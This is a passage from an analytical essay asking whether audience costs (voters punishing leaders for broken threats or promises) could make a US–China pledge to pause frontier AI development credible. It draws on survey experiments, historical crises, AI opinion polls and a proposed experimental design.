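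In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested whether party loyalty further weakens audience costs. During the 2016 presidential transition, they varied whether the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him.

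Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had earlier found that audience costs were much smaller when a president could point to new information. A government that wanted to end a pause could readily cite a scientific discovery, or secret intelligence about its rival that voters couldn't check.

### What happened in real crises

Survey participants read a short, plain statement that the president made a threat and did not carry it out, but citizens in a real crisis may never see the two facts side by side. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore studied the crises since 1945 that seemed most favourable to Fearon's theory, among those in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They found no clear case of what would have been the best evidence for the theory, a public that opposed using force, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished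 the leader for not following through.

The Suez crisis came closest to testing whether the public punishes leaders for backing down. In September 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, 49% of British respondents opposed giving it an ultimatum backed by troops and 34% were in favour. Britain and France issued one anyway at the end of October, bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but accepted a ceasefire on 6 November under financial pressure from the United States. A few days later, 53% of respondents agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. In December, 53% thought it had been right to accept the ceasefire. Eden resigned in January, mainly because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

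Snyder and Borghard dispute the idea that Britain escaped punishment because it had partly carried out its threat. They say that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had succeeded, and that critics on the left attacked the use of force itself. The few Conservatives who complained about the withdrawal had wanted tougher action from the beginning.

President Jimmy Carter did suffer politically over Iran, where students had seized the American embassy in November 1979. In a poll the following April, 77% of Americans said it had been a mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours. Carter did not publicly threaten military action until nine days after that poll. A rescue mission failed a week later, and he lost the election that November. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters wanted a tougher policy and a more capable president. They found no direct complaints that Carter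 had not acted on his words, but the polls had not asked about this, so some voters may have minded.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives the theory more support. In September, President John F. Kennedy warned the Soviet Union not to place offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned that it had done so, he told his advisers that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. He and his brother Robert agreed that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. But much of the public already wanted tougher action against Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers had pressed him to worry about that demand as well as his warning. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ignored his foreign minister's prediction that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States. Even a leader who is constrained at home gains no leverage if the rival ignores the constraint.

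Marc Trachtenberg examined mostly older cases in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He chose crises between great powers that ended without war and in which at least one side was a democracy. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list about a dozen, from 1875 to 1962. Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders do not deliberately trap themselves, that opponents ignore the trap when they do, and that other factors explain the results better. In 1911, for example, the British minister David Lloyd George gave a speech that helped to settle a crisis with Germany over Morocco. Trachtenberg thinks Lloyd George wanted to show that Britain was willing to fight, not to make retreat politically impossible.

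Slantchev agrees that leaders usually avoid trapping themselves, but sees this as support for the theory. Leaders would not need vague wording and secret talks if they could abandon clear public threats without consequences at home. Some leaders do trap themselves. In the same Moroccan crisis, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling, and his government then suffered serious political damage at home over a settlement that Germans saw as humiliating. Slantchev finds the evidence weakest for the claim Trachtenberg relies on most, that opponents ignore audience costs.

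### The same war, read two ways

The 1962 war between China and India shows what the two camps disagree about. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had negotiated over the border in private until 1959, when he published the correspondence. The public was outraged, India refused to make concessions, and China eventually attacked. Slantchev reads this as an example of Fearon's mechanism, in which publicity made it impossible to settle a dispute that the two governments might otherwise have resolved. Snyder and Borghard reply that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win. Nehru chose to push troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down.

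Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Snyder and Borghard count only punishment for breaking a threat. Slantchev also counts punishment for defying a public that has become more warlike during the crisis, partly because of what its leaders told it. The distinction may not matter to a rival trying to predict a government's behaviour, because either kind of punishment can stop a leader from backing down.

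If voters punish a government for breaking its word, whatever they think of the policy, a pledge to pause AI makes the pause more credible as soon as the government gives it. If they punish only policies they dislike, the pledge is believable only as long as voters want the pause, and the pledge itself adds little. The government would then have to persuade its citizens that the pause was wise, and keep them persuaded.

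### Do democracies make more believable threats?

Several statistical studies seemed to support Fearon's prediction about democracies, finding, for instance, that democratic leaders were less likely to back down and that other states were less likely to resist them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined this work in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that in a large share of the cases in the standard datasets, leaders had made no threat of the relevant kind. When they used a dataset of actual military threats instead, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

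Even if democracies do make more believable threats, that would not show that voters punish bluffing. Kenneth Schultz attributed this advantage to opposition parties, which can make a threat more believable by supporting it, because the rival sees a united country, or less believable by attacking it. During the Suez crisis, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw film of a huge antiwar rally in London and dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. British democracy had made Prime Minister Anthony Eden's threat less believable. A pledge to pause AI would also be less believable if the opposition party were promising to restart development after the next election.

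Citizens also have to find out that a leader has broken a commitment before they can punish the leader for it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press for this reason. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates each country's audience costs from its record in disputes, finds that they depend on press freedom as well as the type of government. Elections alone therefore do not guarantee audience costs.

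### Why large audience costs would be hard to find

Schultz also identified the main obstacle to testing the theory with historical cases. Leaders who expect severe punishment at home for breaking a threat will avoid making threats they may have to abandon, so historians are least likely to observe the largest audience costs.

Suppose 50 leaders would each lose 2 points of approval by backing down, and another 50 would each lose 20. Half of the first group bluff and back down, but only one leader in the second group does. The 26 leaders who back down lose 2.7 points on average, but the average loss would be 11 points if all 100 backed down. A historian who studied only the broken threats would conclude that audience costs were trivial.

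Snyder and Borghard accept that this can bias the record, but they think the defence goes too far. Fearon's mechanism requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and some leaders do get caught bluffing. When that happens, at least a few voters, politicians or newspapers ought to complain about the broken threat, but almost none did over Suez.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, are ambivalent about the theory but think case studies are a poor way to refute it. Audience costs could help a public statement influence a rival without leaving visible traces. A leader who planned to use public anger as a bargaining tool would have good reason not to write the plan down, because citizens who learned of it might refuse to go along. Some leaders may also sense that retreat would hurt them without putting it into words. An archive with no mention of audience costs is therefore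 weak evidence that they played no role.

This reply defends the theory but leaves little historical evidence for it, because audience costs would leave no trace when they work and would seldom appear when they fail. Gartzke and Lupu concede that the difficulty of testing the theory is a fair criticism of it. They recommend more experiments on its foundations, especially on whether citizens know enough about foreign policy to notice when a leader doesn't carry out a threat.

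### How much of this applies to a pause?

The experiments are strong evidence that many people, whatever their party, disapprove of a leader who abandons a clear threat. But the effect is smaller than Tomz's comparison suggests, and a plausible excuse reduces it further. The prediction that democracies signal better has held up worst. There is little sign in the historical cases that audience costs often decide a crisis, although, because of the selection problem, these costs could matter more than the record shows.

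Leaders' choice of words may explain much of the gap between surveys and history. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied crises across the twentieth century, found no threat that bound a leader to anything he was not already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them free to claim later that they had kept their word. The president in Tomz's survey experiment made a definite threat and visibly failed to carry it out. A pledge that named the kinds of AI development to stop, and the conditions for restarting, would be more like the threat in the experiment. Because it would be so specific, most governments would be reluctant to make it.

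Nearly all of this research concerns threats of force made during a crisis, whereas a pause pledge is a promise to hold back, made in advance and meant to last for years. Results can differ even for another kind of threat. In the experiment *Trade Rage*, Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported one who made the threat and then backed down. Voters who came to see an AI pause as a mistake might also support a government that abandoned it.

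## Are leaders punished for breaking a promise to hold back?

A government that restarted AI development during a pause would be doing something it had promised not to do. Levy and colleagues call this *backing in*, as opposed to *backing out* of a threat. Their experiment is the closest evidence available on how voters might react to a broken pause.

Abraham Lincoln is one example of a leader who "backed in", meaning that he used force after promising to hold back. In his first inaugural address in 1861, he said that "there will be no invasion" of the Southern states. In late April, after Southern forces had bombarded Fort Sumter, he wrote to a Maryland politician that he still did not intend to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he was holding war councils to authorise an attack there. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the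 First World War, but chose to enter it in March 1917.

If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict ("backing in") as well as leaders who fail to carry out a threat ("backing out"). But voters may dislike empty threats for another reason, such as making the country look weak. A leader could then break a promise of restraint without losing support, and a public pledge to pause AI would not tie the government's hands at home.

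### Six versions of one crisis

Between June and August 2014, Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. All read that one country had invaded another. In three of the six versions of the story, the president "said the United States would stay out of the conflict". In the other three, the president threatened to send forces to help push out the invader if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent the military or did not.

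Some participants who read about a reversal also read that the president had received new information suggesting the new course was in the country's interests, and that military experts agreed. The researchers avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and didn't say how any intervention turned out.

| Group | What the president said | What the president did | Participants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
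| Stay out | Would stay out | Stayed out | 369 | 51% |
| Back in | Would stay out | Sent forces | 372 | 41% |
| Back in, new information | Would stay out | Sent forces, citing new information | 370 | 51% |
| Go in | Would send forces if the attack continued | Sent forces | 365 | 53% |
| Back out | Would send forces if the attack continued | Stayed out | 372 | 29% |
| Back out, new information | Would send forces if the attack continued | Stayed out, citing new information | 378 | 65% |

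To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action. Among those who sent forces without citing new information, approval was 12 points lower if they had promised to stay out than if they had threatened to go in. Among those who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower if they had threatened to go in than if they had promised to stay out. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, or the difference between them, but the 12-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 19 points.

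Once a president had promised to stay out, keeping the promise earned 51% approval and breaking it earned 41%, a difference of 10 points. After a threat to go in, the difference between following through and backing down was 24 points, so the promise gave the president less than half as much political reason to follow through as the threat did. Participants approved about equally of a president who promised to stay out and did so and one who threatened to go in and did so, so these differences probably have little to do with their views on intervention itself.

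The experiment had no group in which the president said nothing and then sent forces. Such a group would have shown how much approval a president who sends forces loses for having first promised not to, which is what a rival deciding whether to trust a pledge would most like to know. Comparing a president who broke a promise to stay out with one who carried out a threat is an imperfect substitute. Some participants may have marked the second president down for making a threat, which would shrink the measured penalty for breaking the promise, while others may have given that president credit for following through, which would inflate it.

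The participants were also younger and better educated than most Americans. About 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of adults nationally, and 47% had a college degree, compared with 30%. When the researchers repeated the main analysis within groups such as men, women and graduates, they got similar results, though some were less certain because the groups were smaller.

Participants rated the president's first statement before they learned what the president did. This may have drawn their attention to any inconsistency and exaggerated the penalties. The researchers dropped that question in a smaller follow-up survey and got much the same results.

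### Why backing in might cost less

Levy and colleagues suggest that people may excuse a president who "backs in", or goes to war after promising not to, by assuming that the president had a reason. Among participants who had read nothing about new information, the share who thought the president had probably received some was 8 percentage points higher when the president had backed in than when the president had backed out.

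Another possible explanation is that the threat was clearer than the promise. The president threatened to send forces if the attack continued, so everyone could tell when the threat was supposed to be carried out. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and participants may have taken it to mean that the country would stay out for now. If so, a president who later intervened would not have been obviously inconsistent. Levy and colleagues did not test other wordings, such as a promise never to intervene under any circumstances.

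A reciprocal pledge to pause for as long as the rival does would be clearer than the promise in the experiment, because it would state how long the pause lasts. Voters could not easily assume it meant only "for now". If this explanation is right, the penalty for breaking such a pledge could be larger than 12 points, provided voters can tell whether the rival is still pausing.

An empty threat raised the share of participants who considered the president incompetent by more than 30 points, but a broken promise to stay out raised it by only 8. The broken promise also did little to make participants think that the president had hurt the country's reputation. Yet the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat.

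The participants recognised that backing in would make the United States harder to trust, but they punished the president for it only about half as much as for backing out. This is discouraging for a government that hopes to make a pause believable through audience costs, because its voters may understand that restarting would damage the country's credibility and still not hold it against the leader.

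### A replication that found no penalty

Two later experiments had different results. Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) used a design similar to Levy's and also found that citizens punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino repeated Levy's experiment in July and August 2021 and reported the results in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). A president again lost support by backing out, but participants were no less supportive of a president who backed in than of one who acted consistently.

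Takei and Paolino suggest that researchers may have overstated how much people care about consistency, or that people may care about it only at certain times or in certain contexts.

A third possibility is that the penalty exists but is smaller than Levy and colleagues estimated. An experiment with groups as large as theirs would detect a 12-point penalty about nine times in ten, but would detect a 4-point penalty, the bottom of their range, only about one time in five. The 2021 result is therefore hard to reconcile with a stable 12-point penalty but compatible with a small one.

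The difference in dates is a possible explanation, though not an obvious one. Takei and Paolino ran their survey seven years after the original, while the United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan. If people were tired of war, they should have disapproved more of any president who sent troops, whether or not that president had promised to stay out. To remove the penalty for backing in, events would have had to change how much people cared about the promise. A different scenario is an unlikely explanation, because Takei and Paolino repeated an existing experiment.

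The penalty for an empty threat appeared in both 2014 and 2021, while the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint appeared in 2014 but not in 2021. One failed replication does not refute the penalty for a broken promise, especially as Quek found it too. That penalty is probably real in some circumstances, though it is smaller and less dependable than the one for an empty threat. Nobody has yet shown what those circumstances are. This matters a great deal for a pause, because a rival would have to rely on it for years while wars, elections and changes in AI repeatedly altered the circumstances.

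For the penalty to make a promise believable, the rival also has to expect it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this for threats in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute over an American military base abroad. Some read that the leader of a hostile country had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing, while others read that the leader had made no threat. Those who read about the empty threat were 28.6 points less likely to think that the leader's own people approved.

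These participants correctly predicted how people react to empty threats. They might find it harder to predict how people react to a broken promise of restraint, since experiments that measured this directly have had conflicting results.

### New information as an excuse

Presidents who change course usually give a reason. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) tested how people judge a president who abandons a threat after receiving new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39% of participants approved of this president, compared with 33% who approved of one who had stayed out from the start. The difference was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a penalty for the empty threat. Levendusky and Horowitz found that whether people punished a leader depended in large part on how competent they thought the leader was, and a leader who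 responds to good evidence can look prudent.

Levy and colleagues borrowed this treatment for their own experiment and got a stronger result. New information raised approval of the president who backed out from 29% to 65%, the highest of their six groups. It raised approval of the president who backed in from 41% to 51%.

The paper stresses that new information helped much less with backing in. For a pause, it matters more that backing in had lost the president less approval to begin with. Using new information as an excuse recovered 10 of the 12 points lost by being inconsistent. This left the president with 51% approval, the same as one who stayed consistent, so a president with a believable excuse had no political reason to keep the promise.

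The effect of an excuse may be even larger than this, because the president who kept the promise had received no information suggesting that intervention was in the country's interests. If participants had read that the president had such information and stayed out anyway, fewer might have approved. Similarly, if a government announced that its pause on AI development was harming the country, it could lose support by continuing the pause.

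The new information in the experiment combined fresh intelligence with agreement among military experts. Levy and colleagues tested the two separately in a follow-up survey and found that each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, with intelligence reducing it slightly more.

### When the excuse is that the rival cheated

A reciprocal pledge lapses if the rival resumes, so a government that wants to restart needs only to announce that the rival has done so. Restarting breaks the pledge only if the announcement is false, but the government can make the same announcement either way.

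If a government broke its promise to pause AI and accused a rival of cheating, voters would struggle to tell whether the accusation was true. The government might withhold its evidence to protect its sources, and the rival would deny the accusation either way.

The approval figures from Levy's experiment can illustrate the problem, although they come from a scenario about war. Suppose a president loses 10 points for restarting without an excuse and nothing for restarting with an excuse that voters believe. If there is a 30% chance that someone exposes a false excuse, using one loses the president 3 points on average. If restarting would also win the president 5 points from voters who want to stay ahead in AI, lying would still raise the president's approval on average. It would lower approval only if the chance of exposure were above 50%.

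Voters might be angrier about the lie than about the restart. If a president has a 30% chance of being caught and would lose 20 points if that happened, the expected loss is 6 points, more than the 5 the lie could gain. So it could help if people at home whom voters trust, such as opposition politicians with access to the intelligence, could check the accusation. In Levy's experiment, nobody contested the president's account. Participants read as fact that the information existed and that the experts agreed. The excuse would probably have worked less well if others had openly disputed it.

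The same excuse makes the pledge's threat to resume more believable, because a president who resumed for a genuine reason would lose little or no support at home. A rival thinking of cheating should therefore not expect American voters to stop their government from resuming once they learn of the cheating. But the excuse also protects a president who falsely claims that the rival cheated.

The rival's actions can also affect how much a leader is punished for backing down. In *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek tested three ways a state could make it easier for its opponent to back down: making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, and appealing to norms. He found that they could reduce both the opponent's audience costs and the damage people thought backing down would do to its reputation.

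Quek studied how to help an opponent concede, but a country that wants its rival to stay paused should avoid giving the rival's leader reasons to restart that voters would accept. For example, if China began building a huge data centre that the pledge allowed, an American president could call it preparation for cheating. China could make that accusation less convincing by explaining the project in advance and letting inspectors see it.

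### When voters already have a view

Participants in Levy's experiment judged an invented war between unnamed countries. Few could have had firm opinions about it beforehand, so the president's consistency may have mattered more to them than it would in a dispute they knew well.

*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2014) examined this problem in an experiment on trade agreements. Chaudoin pointed out that people care about the policy a leader chooses as well as whether it matches an earlier commitment. People who already had an opinion on trade reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement. The strong reactions came from people with no firm opinion on trade.

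If the same is true of a pause, the promise itself would mainly influence undecided voters. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 45 want AI development to stay paused, 35 want it to resume, and 20 have no view. A government that resumed development would anger many of the 45, whether or not it had made a promise, and please most of the 35. If half of the undecided voters turned against the government for breaking its word, the promise would have changed the minds of 10 voters in 100.

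A broken promise would probably change fewer minds as people learned more about AI. If 15 of the 20 undecided voters took a side during the pause, a broken promise would change the minds of only two or three of the remaining five. The pause would then depend almost entirely on whether most voters still wanted it.

This reasoning assumes that people react to a broken promise on AI as they do to a broken trade agreement. Trade affects jobs and prices that people already know about, while many voters may find it hard to judge whether a particular kind of AI research should resume. They might then pay more attention to whether the government had kept its word, or they might just as easily accept whatever it told them about the danger from the rival.

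Public support for restraint may also depend on what people think the other side is doing. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the laws of war. He found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to do the same. Similarly, voters' belief that the rival has stopped could help keep a pause popular. An accusation of cheating would then give the government an excuse to restart and remove one reason some voters wanted the pause.

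## Would voters punish a leader for resuming AI development?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether voters would punish a leader for ending an AI pause or breaking an AI agreement. The closest evidence comes from experiments on war and trade. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make a state's assurances credible, but they doubt this would hold for a promise to an adversary. Polls show what Americans think about slowing AI down, but how those people would treat a president who sped it up again has to be inferred.

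### How many people want AI to stop?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same overall figure, 63%, in February.

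People who think AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. More direct questions about stopping appear in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which used volunteers from online panels. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of development.

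| Poll | Sample | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, published October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
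| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Four options for what US companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for stopping AI development ranges from about a fifth to about two-thirds across polls, probably in large part because the polls offer different alternatives. Many people choose a ban over no rules, but prefer safety standards to a ban. A president who wants to end a pause could therefore replace it with strict safety standards, which most voters already preferred to a ban.

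The same AI Policy Institute survey suggests a limit to this, since 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, a president who restarted work on such systems would probably need to argue that someone had found a way to control them.

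### What happens when the question mentions China

Pollsters have mostly asked whether the United States should be careful with AI even if China is not, and their results depend on how plainly they state the risk of losing to China.

Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not mention falling behind. In April, a majority of voters still chose stricter rules when the question did mention it, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). In September, however, a Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) found people split over whether it was acceptable to slow down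 and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, participants considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible then rose by 14 points to 33%, but half still preferred limits.

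A reciprocal pause should be more popular than a unilateral slowdown, because it removes the main objection as long as China complies. But many people think the United States is already behind. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. People who believe China is ahead may see a pause as a way of making its lead permanent.

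### Why supporters of a pause might not punish a leader who ends it

Voters can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, but voting against a president because of AI may mean accepting an opponent whose views on taxes or immigration they dislike.

To punish a leader for resuming development, voters also need a better candidate to vote for. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. If both candidates would restart development, a voter who wants the pause to continue cannot use the election to punish anyone. An American president in a second term cannot run again, so any punishment would fall on the party's next candidate.

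Even if most voters think AI is moving too fast, a restart might lose the president's party few votes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters think AI is moving too fast, and 20 of those 64 care enough for a restart to affect their vote. If 12 of the 20 already vote against the president's party, eight are left. If half of those eight stay because they expect the opponent to restart too, the other four switch. If two other voters come over to the president's party because they want faster AI, its net loss is two votes in 100. That would still cut its margin over the opponent by four points, which could decide a close election.

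There is little good data on how much AI matters to people's votes. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) reported in a polling memo that 76% of voters prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks, but that figure doesn't measure how many would give up something else for regulation. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, which is a prediction about politics rather than a measure of their own priorities. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. That could change quickly if a president announced a pause and the other party opposed it, and party loyalty might then decide how many people minded a restart.

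*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet he has rejected calls for a pause. This is a rough indication of how little majority opinion constrains a leader. But Trump never promised a pause, so his case doesn't show how much more voters would punish a leader for breaking such a promise.

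### What voters did about data centres

American voters have had one chance to vote directly on an AI-related question. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

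The results show that opposition to AI's infrastructure extends beyond survey answers. They fit an earlier survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), conducted in February and March, in which 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Republicans also opposed them, by a smaller margin of 38% to 28%.

But opponents of the projects complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A town can avoid these problems by turning the data centre away, and the company can still train its next model elsewhere. A national pause could stop the training while existing data centres kept running today's AI services and using as much water as before. Voters also answered a single question on the ballot, whereas a president's decision to restart would be one issue among others when they chose between candidates.

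Worry about AI itself may account for some of the opposition to data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules. The share was 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety and security requirements for the AI systems inside and rules to protect jobs. However, the question drew attention to AI rules and combined safety with job protection.

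Local measures against data centres may matter most in practice to a leader thinking of resuming AI development. If a restart required many new data centres, people who don't care about the pledge could oppose the restart for local reasons.

### Who would press to resume, and who would resist?

Organised groups would press a government to end a pause long before an election. Investors who had paid for chips and data centres expecting more powerful models would lose money every month of the pause. AI companies would want to use their research teams before the researchers left. Some of the companies' leaders have called for a slowdown, but they would find it harder to support one in its third year than in advance. Their public appeals would probably achieve less than private lobbying, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in these leaders.

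Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects organisations with an economic stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing an agreement, regardless of the condition's purpose. If the condition were a safety test, they would try to pass it whether or not their systems were safe. If it were a date, developers could prepare to expand while they waited, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

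Defence officials would argue instead that the rival might be secretly gaining a military advantage. Their access to classified intelligence would make them useful allies for a president looking for a reason to restart. Ordinary users would probably press less hard, because a pause on frontier development need not take away the services they already have, and people seldom campaign for products that don't exist yet. Patients hoping for a particular medical advance might be an exception.

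On the other side, safety campaigners, people living near proposed data centres and workers who fear for their jobs would oppose resuming development. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 voters in March and found 79% concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI. Older voters might also oppose it, because the AI Policy Institute found 73% of those aged 65 and over more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Finke points out that some groups might try to keep an agreement in place even after safe development became possible.

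Supporters of a pause would outnumber the AI companies, but each company would gain far more from ending the pause than each supporter would from keeping it, and the companies already employ lobbyists. Between elections, a president might therefore face steady pressure to resume development, and learn only at the next election how many voters objected.

### The reason for resuming

If inspectors confirmed that China had resumed, voters would have no broken promise to punish, and many might punish a president who stayed paused.

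If China denied cheating and the inspectors could not decide, many Americans would be inclined to believe the president's accusation. When America's New Majority Project asked about compliance, only 4% had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party. The dispute could last, because governments can disagree for years about whether a state had the right to leave an agreement. Finke gives the example of North Korea, since the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

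A president who resumed AI development to gain an advantage while China was still paused would break the pledge outright. Voters' fear of falling behind would be a poor defence, since China had stopped. Voters seem most likely to punish a president in this case, so a president with this motive would probably claim one of the other motives instead. The war experiments suggest that this could work, because a believable excuse recovered most of the approval lost by breaking a promise.

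### An experiment that could answer the question

Researchers could test these guesses by asking people to imagine that the United States and China have both halted frontier AI development for a year. Half would read that the president had publicly promised to stay paused for as long as China did, and the other half that the president had paused without saying for how long.

Participants would then read one of three pieces of news: China is still paused, the president has accused China of cheating and China denies it, or inspectors have proved that China cheated. Finally, they would read that the president either resumed or stayed paused. A president who resumed while China was still paused would say the aim was to get ahead. Researchers would randomly assign participants across every combination, creating 12 groups. The groups in which the president stayed paused would need to read the same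 news about China as the others, so that researchers could see whether keeping the promise became unpopular.

The researchers would measure approval of the president and how respondents intend to vote at the next election. They should ask about AI in a separate survey some weeks earlier, so that those questions don't influence reactions to the story. They should also vary the president's party, as Evers and colleagues varied the leader's name, because Democrats and Republicans differ over the pace of AI.

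The groups without a promise matter because some people would dislike a restart whatever the president had said. These invented approval figures, which assume China is still paused, show how to separate that dislike from disapproval of the president's inconsistency.

| | President stays paused | President resumes | Approval lost by resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 54% | 42% | 12 points |
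| Promise | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

A president who resumes AI development loses 12 points even without having promised not to, because people dislike the return to it. With a promise, the loss is 20 points. Of the additional eight, six come from people who think less of a president who resumes after promising not to, and two from people who give a president credit for keeping a promise. A study that looked only at presidents who had promised would find the 20-point loss and might attribute all of it to the broken promise. Kertzer and Brutger use similar reasoning to separate disapproval of a threat from disapproval of abandoning it.

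A popular new use for AI could remove the 12 points, leaving China to rely on the eight.

Repeating the calculation for each piece of news would show when the promise constrains the president. These figures are also invented. A minus sign means resuming raises approval.

| News about China | Lost by resuming, no promise | Lost by resuming, promise | Added by the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still paused | 12 points | 20 points | 8 points |
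| Disputed cheating | 3 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Proven cheating | −15 points | −15 points | 0 points |

With results like these, voters would support the pledge's threat to resume and would penalise an open betrayal. The weak point would be the middle row, because a president could reduce the loss from 20 points to six by making an accusation that nobody could prove or disprove.

Researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group, or nearly 15,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point contribution from the promise. Battiston and colleagues' survey was not much smaller. Measuring approval on a finer scale than yes or no could reduce the number needed.

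A story about a single decision makes that decision seem more important than it would be in an election, so voting intention needs a further test. Researchers could show people pairs of candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and health care as well as AI. Some candidates would have resumed development after promising not to, and others without having promised anything. The difference in support between these two groups would show how many votes candidates lost by breaking the promise when voters also had other issues to weigh.

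## Can a one-party state bind itself, and do foreign audiences punish broken promises?

Voters could help enforce only the American promise in a reciprocal pause, because Chinese citizens could not vote out a government that restarted development. Fearon expected democracies to make more believable threats for this reason. An American president deciding whether to pause would want to know who else could punish a Chinese leader for breaking a pledge, and whether losing other countries' trust would hurt Beijing enough to deter it.

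### Who can punish an autocrat?

Most autocrats need a small group of officials, officers or relatives to keep them in power. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argued that such a group can act as an audience much as voters do. For the group to tie a leader's hands, its members must be able and willing to act together, and they must think worse of a leader who abandons a threat than of one who never made it. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

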